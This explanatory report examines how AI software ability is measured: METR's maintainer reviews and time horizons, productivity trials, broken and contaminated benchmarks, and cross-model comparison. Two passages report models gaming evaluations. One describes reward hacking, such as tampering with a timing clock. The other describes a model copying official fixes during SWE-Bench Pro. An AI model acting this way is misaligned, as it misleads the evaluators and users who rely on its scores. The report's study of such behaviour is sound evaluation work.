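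METR also found that the gap was growing by about ten points a year, but this trend largely disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release.

### From a 70% pass rate to an acceptance rate

The director in Ganhotra's example would want to know how many acceptable patches a 70% score represents. METR's averages imply that maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected about 20% more but rated them at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The remaining 40% were further off. If these shares also hold for the director's model, and maintainers reject everything that fails the tests, 100 bug reports would turn out as follows.

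| Outcome | Patches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fails the tests | 30 |
| Passes and is accepted | 28 |
| Passes and is rejected, but is nearly acceptable | 14 |
| Passes and is rejected, with more work needed | 28 |

The 70% score thus corresponds to an acceptance rate of 28%. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a fairer figure is the ratio of the two rates, 28/68, or about 41%.

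The assumption about failed patches makes little difference. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. At that rate, about one of the 30 failures in the table would be valid.

The assumption that the shares apply to other models and reviewers matters much more. The shares are averages over models from 2024 and 2025, and a newer model may write cleaner code. A company's reviewers may also be stricter or more lenient than the maintainers of a popular open-source library.

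### Would feedback close the gap?

One could reply that maintainers often reject code for its style, and that a model could revise its patch if told what was wrong. METR largely agrees, saying that the study does not show a basic limit on what the models can do and that it expects better instructions to remove many of the problems. The comparison with people was also unequal, because human programmers usually revise their work after comments from reviewers, whereas the models had a single attempt.

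In the worked example, if the model fixed all 14 of the nearly acceptable patches after one round of comments, its total would rise from 28 to 42. To match the human figure of 68, it would also have to fix 26 of the 28 patches that needed more work. Small style corrections would therefore close only part of the gap. A model might also fix the larger faults once someone pointed them out, but METR didn't test this.

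Feedback also takes up a reviewer's time. A mostly finished patch is useful, but someone has to find what is missing. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work at 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the companies' software output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, this was because code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

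The rejections are therefore better evidence of how much supervision these models needed than of whether they could find and repair a bug. The director needs to know both, and a test score measures only the second.

### Whether developers worked faster with AI

METR had already measured AI's usefulness more directly in a trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and writing code that maintainers would accept makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

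The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial that METR began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero change.

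Becker and colleagues do not trust these figures, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that forbade AI.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each. Over all ten tasks, it reduces the work from 100 hours to 64. But if she leaves those four out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial will show that AI saves no time.

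The held-back tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Becker and colleagues believe, partly because of what participants told them, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but they call their data very weak evidence about how much.

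METR has since tried a design that avoids much of the selection problem, because participants couldn't choose their tasks and none had to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also scores only the program's running time, which is about as easy to measure automatically as a hidden test result, and leaves out the judgement of code quality that the maintainers supplied.

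### What has replaced the benchmark

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public part of this benchmark has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it.

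This time the audit also looked for lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The top score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but by OpenAI's two counts only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken tasks.

Some models had also found the answers during the test. A project's stored history can include the official fix, and an agent with access to the history or the internet can copy it. According to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to both the history and the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% applies to all its successes, Opus had looked up the answers to about 55% of the tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when it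 couldn't. It could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking, so copying raised the score by much less than the share of copied answers would suggest.

By December 2026, no single benchmark had taken over as the common standard. The newer ones each try to repair particular faults:

- **Senior SWE-Bench** addresses rigid tests and poor code quality. One SWE-Bench Pro task has instructions of about 6,000 characters, full of names that the solution must use. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* describes shorter, more natural requests, with an AI agent that writes tests to suit each solution. Part of the score depends on whether the code follows the project's habits. The weak point is that the agent writing the tests can make mistakes of its own.
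- **Real-SWE** addresses contamination by using private code licensed from companies. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), published in September, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so one unusual task can move a score a long way.
- **Developers' internal benchmarks** also keep the tasks out of training data. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI published no scores for other companies' models and no details of the tasks.

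Another option is to combine several benchmarks, so that a fault in any one has less effect on the overall result. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 scores slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's combined index for software engineering, 167 to 164. Combining scores helps less if the benchmarks share a fault, such as reliance on hidden tests from public projects.

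Public tasks leak into training data, but keeping tasks private makes them hard for outsiders to check. Ganhotra argues that every published coding score should come with an audit trail listing the faults found, the steps taken against leakage and a second score on the cleanest tasks. Companies could do this for internal benchmarks too, though readers would have to trust much of what the companies reported.

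No one appears to have repeated METR's maintainer review with late-2026 models, so it is unknown how much of their passing code maintainers would accept. The closest recent evidence is about office work in general. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its capability index.

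## METR's time horizon: measuring ability by task length

A score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified gives little indication of how much work the solved tasks involve, and a benchmark made mostly of small repairs has little left to measure once models pass nearly all of them. METR's time horizon instead measures ability by task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

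METR's plot of these figures against release dates is among the best-known charts in AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### From human times to a curve

To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, whereas the ordinary average is five. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and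 relies on an expert's estimate.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a suite of 228 tasks. The easiest, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a few seconds. One of the hardest, which takes about 30 hours, is to fix a four-wheeled robot's steering program so that the robot follows curves quickly even when its wheels slip. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

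METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t).

The fit estimates two numbers for each model, the horizon h and the slope β. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Halving the task's length adds β to the left-hand side, which is the logarithm of the odds of success.

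Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by the slope gives about 2.31, the number of times the 8-hour horizon must be halved to reach the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 8 / 2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours.

The logistic curve is a choice of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it with a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time. The exponential curve assumes the same risk of a fatal mistake in each hour of work, much like a constant risk of error per move in the Tower of Hanoi. The two curves look like this for a model with an 8-hour horizon.

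| Human time | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 6% |

On the Project Euler problems, both approaches ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. But the table shows that the choice between them matters a lot for tasks several times longer than the horizon. The Project Euler study treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, which seems right, since the curve doesn't explain why models fail.

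### What an 8-hour horizon means

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original authors, corrected the most common misreading, that a model with an 8-hour horizon can work alone for 8 hours. The 8 hours are how long the task would take a person, which serves as a measure of its difficulty. A model usually finishes much faster when it succeeds. A model that runs unattended for a whole day may still have a short horizon if it spends the day on easy tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which don't make a thousand-hour task because a thousand people could do them at once.

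The person is also new to the work. Most of METR's tasks need no knowledge of an existing project, so the right comparison is with a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who already knew the code might do the same job much faster.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can come from two patterns. A model might have an even chance on every task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. METR found a mixture of the two in GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Retrying a failed task may therefore not help.

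Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work, so a time horizon is close to meaningless without a named kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) took the method beyond software. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at reading the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

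### Running out of long tasks

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each estimate. To calculate it, METR redraws the set of tasks at random many times, refits the curve each time and measures how much the horizon varies. The intervals for recent models have become very wide.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
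| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs to see the model fail enough tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. If a redrawn set happens to leave out the few long tasks it failed, almost no failures on long tasks remain to lower the curve, and the estimated horizon rises sharply. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours (the figure before a later correction) to 8 or 20.

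When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The interval for Mythos lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the intervals alone can't show which model is better. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks and an unusual set of tasks tends to shift both estimates in the same direction.

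The long tasks are also the ones with the least reliable human times. METR increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as one reason she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Timing people is expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks for it.

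METR and Epoch AI developed MirrorCode to try to find longer tasks. In one task, Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer weeks, which is far beyond a 12-hour horizon. But an existing program shows in detail what the new one has to do, and few long jobs come with such a complete specification. The MirrorCode tasks were less representative than those in METR's suite, and models had partly saturated them before the benchmark was finished.

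### METR's tests of its own assumptions

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had been penalising steep curves. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's Alexander Barry then checked how much other choices in the analysis mattered, mainly using Opus 4.6.

In one analysis, he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. In the real data, Opus sometimes fails very short tasks, and a steep curve predicts almost no such failures. The fitted curve is therefore shallower and takes longer to fall to 50%. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

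Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The fit that best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting used the same slope for all models.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so contamination could have raised the scores. Leaving these tasks out changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models, but cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry found Opus 4.6 good at this type of problem in general, and suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* had already warned that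 a model's horizon might rise sharply if it got a few long tasks right through luck or overfitting.

Errors in the human times are harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

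Most of these changes leave the horizon inside METR's published interval, which is a reason to trust the intervals and to be cautious about the headline figure. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of the statistical choices. The harness seems to matter less here than it did for ARC-AGI-3. METR has run models in Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference from the results with its own software.

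### Equal ratios and unequal steps

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task gets harder for a model by the same amount each time the time humans take to complete it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, based on which students answered which questions correctly. They then compared each task's estimated difficulty with the time it takes humans.

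Task difficulty for models rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Their version of the curve, which allows for the flat stretch, predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The finding therefore changes the picture of progress in the GPT-4 era more than the estimates for Opus 4.6 or Mythos.

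Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score without converting anything into hours. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's figures. METR's numbers may therefore measure software ability well even where they are a poor guide to the length of task a model can do.

Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more general objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that benchmark results may be able to rank models but not to show how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. If so, they can't answer questions such as whether progress is speeding up. The flat stretch is a good example of this problem. Nguyen and Fithian's correction only partly solves it, since their difficulty scale also comes from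 a statistical model. Nguyen and Fithian also say there is no reason to expect the nearly straight relationship to continue for tasks longer than those in the suite.

### The doubling time

Kwa thinks the growth rate was always the important result, and it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The strongest support for this view is ErnestScribbler's late November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). METR treats the human time for each task as exact and ignores people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler accounted for both sources of uncertainty.

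Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is probably longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case.

An error that affects all models by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours are all too low by a factor of 2.3, the true figures are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and each is still double the one before. Even an error that affects only the latest models has a limited effect on the doubling time over a long period. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is only 6 hours, the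 doubling time becomes 5.2 months.

The doubling time is less steady when the tasks themselves change, as METR's own comparison of its two suites shows.

| Period | Original suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the top row agree partly because METR used the old estimates for the earliest models to calculate both. In the bottom row, doubling every 109 days means that horizons grow about tenfold a year, while doubling every 89 days means they grow about seventeenfold.

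An error that grows with task length could also distort the trend. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR might have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks were systematically too high or too low. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with those for easier tasks. METR's public data isn't enough to test this. The long-run trend is solid evidence that models became able to do much longer software tasks, but the evidence that progress recently sped up is weaker.

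### Reliability and real work

Gary Marcus, who drew attention to the Apple puzzles, objects that a 50% success rate is far from reliable. Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On METR's own curve, the model with an 8-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have a 98% horizon of only about five minutes. METR can't check such a figure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

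How much time an unreliable model saves depends on how quickly someone can spot its failures. Suppose a model succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a person 8 hours, and the person checks each result and redoes the work by hand if it is wrong. If checking takes half an hour, each task takes the person 4.5 hours on average, which is a large saving. If checking takes four hours, the average is 8 hours and the model saves no time.

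The usual reply to Marcus is that the trend can be informative even when the levels aren't. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. Kwa's note weakens this evidence a little, because both figures come from the same two-parameter curve and aren't fully independent. The reply is still useful to anyone who wants to know how fast AI is improving, but not to a manager who needs to know the level to decide what to delegate this week.

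The trend may also differ between METR's tasks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. Extending the chart gives the best models of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he compares the same models on both measures.

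Naam's comparison is weaker because he had no METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to fulfil. If 15% were impossible, the model in the worked example would have to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall from 1.6 hours to about 20 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

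However, a fixed share of impossible requests would lower the horizon without slowing its growth. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Four months is a short period, but the slower growth challenges METR's chart more seriously than the size of the gap does, because METR's defenders consider the growth rate the most reliable part of the result.

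### How cheating changes the estimate

Models sometimes pass a task by reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the work. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might tamper with the clock that times it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such cases in the records. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to rescore them. When METR revised its suite, it also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on.

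The scoring rule can change the time horizon by hours. Suppose that in 100 attempts at 8-hour tasks, a model passes 50 without cheating, cheats on 10 and fails 40. The estimates below assume that the slope stays at 0.6 and that cheating matters equally at every task length.

| Treatment of the 10 cheating attempts | Success rate at 8 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 8 hours |
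| Leave them out | 56% | About 10 hours |
| Count them as passes | 60% | About 13 hours |

Counting attempts where the model cheated as failures is the best choice for someone who wants to use the model, because a faked result is worthless. But it may understate what the model could have done if it had tried to solve the task properly. Leaving these attempts out assumes that the model would have solved these tasks as often as the others, which is generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as passes measures how well the model can satisfy a grader. Any cheating that the reviewers miss also counts as a pass. The suite has so few long tasks that the scoring of one or two could greatly change the strongest models' results.

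### The update of November 2026

METR released a major update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

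The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original one. This addresses the shortage of long tasks that made the Opus 4.6 and Mythos figures so uncertain. But the new lengths are estimates, so Cunningham's concern about systematic errors applies even more to them than to the old ones. Nguyen and Fithian's warning applies too, because the relationship between human time and difficulty may bend again in this range. Given results for each task, their method could show whether it does.

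METR also added more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, which it chose because they resemble parts of AI research. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. The count of zero useful designs depends on how strict the judges were, and METR's staff may also reject most of the ideas that people bring them. Neither task gives a time horizon in the usual sense, because that requires a clear pass or failure and a known human completion time. It's hard to say how long a person takes to have a good idea for a test.

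The contrast with coding probably comes from training, because reinforcement learning is much harder to apply where no program can check the answer. Success at choosing a research direction, for example, may be ill-defined or take years to confirm. Kwa had pointed out in January that developers can also train models on anything METR can grade automatically. METR's standard tasks may therefore overstate how well models do at work that can't be graded automatically, much as the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified passed code that maintainers rejected.

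Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised predictions of very rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. For automating AI research, the next question is whether scores on the judgement tasks rise with the time horizon. If they stay flat while the horizon keeps doubling, people will still have to choose what to work on and decide whether the results are good.

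## Carrying a finding from one model to the next

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon METR had measured. On 8 July, Google moved it to the archive of Android Bench, a benchmark for Android programming. Google also archived Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in METR's maintainer review. According to Google's *Changelog* (2026), the benchmark switched to a new test framework the same day, so a difference between an archived score and a later one may reflect the change in framework as well as the change in model.

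Research papers can't keep up with the pace of model releases. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) puts the usual delay between submission and publication at the main AI conferences at five to six months. On one version of Epoch AI's *Models* list, all ten top-ranked models came out between 5 March and 3 September 2026. A paper submitted at the start of March and published six months later could not have included any of them. Preprints appear sooner, but the experiments still take time. Developers also eventually stop serving old models, after which outsiders can't repeat experiments on closed ones.

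A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) lists two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one from June 2024 and one from October. The later one is 0.16 units higher on the paper's capability scale, about as much as the best models were gaining every three and a half months. Similarly, the o3 that OpenAI released was not the o3 that had taken the ARC test. Settings can also change a model's score. GPT-6 Astra had two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness.

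### Which tests companies report

To compare a new model with an older one, a reader needs at least one test that both have taken under similar conditions. Release announcements often don't provide one. Baack and colleagues found that 11 developers highlighted a total of 231 benchmarks when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were highlighted by only one developer, including 89 (38.5% of the total) that appeared in a single release. The other 57 can be used to track one developer's models over time, but not to compare them with another developer's.

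The most popular benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. If benchmarks had been chosen independently for each announcement, two announcements picked at random would both have included AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agentic work, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers who say a new model is better at "reasoning" may therefore be using different tests from the ones they used to say the same about the old model.

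Baack and colleagues looked only at press releases and company blogs, not at model cards, the longer technical documents in which companies often publish more results, so the true overlap is probably larger. They also had only one year of data, so they can't say whether companies are becoming less consistent. Within 2025, they found that announcements increasingly highlighted tests of agents, while tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning became less common.

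*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, shows that a company's scores may not be comparable from one model to the next. In December 2025, OpenAI reported GPT-5.2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Three months later, it reported GPT-5.4's score on MMLU-Pro instead. MMLU-Pro has harder questions and ten answer options instead of four, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 25% to 10%. The difference between the two models' scores therefore doesn't measure improvement.

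Two models' scores on a benchmark of the same name may not be comparable. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that developers sometimes use different harnesses under one benchmark name, and that scores on different versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents, are not directly comparable.

Companies often have good reasons to drop a test, such as saturation or the faults in SWE-bench Verified, but they don't always drop tests with known faults. In July 2025, a review found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 came after the review.

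### How far a claim can travel

The evidence needed to carry a finding from one model to the next depends on what the finding is about. Beger's team found that about 27% of o3's correct ConceptARC grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Because this finding is about o3 specifically, it remains true when OpenAI releases a successor, but it can't be used to predict what the successor will do.

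To recheck such a claim later, a researcher needs the exact version, the settings, the harness and the model's answer to each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers and researchers should publish these answers by default. Its archive already holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items. If someone discovers a grading fault like the one in CORE-Bench, they can rescore the old answers even when the model is no longer available, which they couldn't do with only an average score.

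Other claims are about a training method. Valmeekam's team found that rewarding a maze model only for correct paths made its written traces less valid. To apply this finding to a new model, researchers would need to see the same effect in several models that differ in other ways, and to know that the new model's developer used the method. Outsiders can test for the effect in small open models, but they can rarely confirm that a commercial developer used the method, because companies keep most of their training secret.

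The most ambitious claims are about language models in general. "Language models can't solve problems in a shuffled alphabet" was a generalisation from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and one newer model that solves them reliably is enough to refute it. To support such a claim, researchers need either results from models of many sizes, from many developers and years, or a reason that applies to every language model. One such reason is that models do a fixed amount of computation per token. Conclusions that follow from this should hold for as long as developers keep that design.

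Successes also may not carry over from one model to another. OpenAI's proofs show that some language models can do original mathematics, but it doesn't follow that a small, cheap model from the same company can.

### Putting two tests on one scale

When two models have taken different tests, a third set of results can sometimes link them. The simplest method gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty, measured in the same units:

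P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The score rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

Suppose model M scores 73% on test A and 27% on test B. Its ability is one unit above A's difficulty and one unit below B's, so B is two units harder than A. Model N has taken only B and scored 50%. Its ability therefore equals B's difficulty, two units above A's, so the formula predicts a score of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 88%, on A.

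Adding the 46-point difference between M's two scores would have put N at 96%. The formula gives a lower figure because each unit of ability adds fewer points as a score approaches 100%.

The prediction fails if M's harness changed between the tests. Suppose M took B with a harness that discarded its notes, and this lowered its ability by one unit. With its usual harness, M would have scored 50% on B, the same as N. M and N are then equally able, B is only one unit harder than A, and N should score 73% on A. The original calculation counted the harness's effect as extra difficulty in B, and so overestimated N's ability.

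It also fails if the tests depend on different abilities. Suppose A is a mathematics test, B is a programming test, and N's developer concentrated on programming. N's 50% on B is then weak evidence of its mathematical ability. If that ability equals A's difficulty, N will score 50% on A, however well it programs.

These three scores would not reveal either problem, but scores from more models on both tests would help. If another model scored 50% on A and 27% on B, its results would put the tests one unit apart instead of two, and the disagreement would be a reason to look for a changed harness or a second ability.

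### Epoch AI's combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to many tests at once, combining 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It is based on the paper by Ho and colleagues, which Google DeepMind funded, but Epoch AI owns the index.

The index adds a slope for each benchmark to the formula. It multiplies ability minus difficulty by this slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 points on the index.

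| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point improvement adds 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other. A company could make a new model look like a small or a large advance by choosing which benchmark to highlight.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates everything else relative to them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's value can shift slightly when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested that model, because the calculation fits all the models and benchmarks together. It also says that ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis disagrees because, as with IQ, the statistical model's assumptions determine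 the size of each step. His objection is weaker against predictions of a missing score, because anyone can check them.

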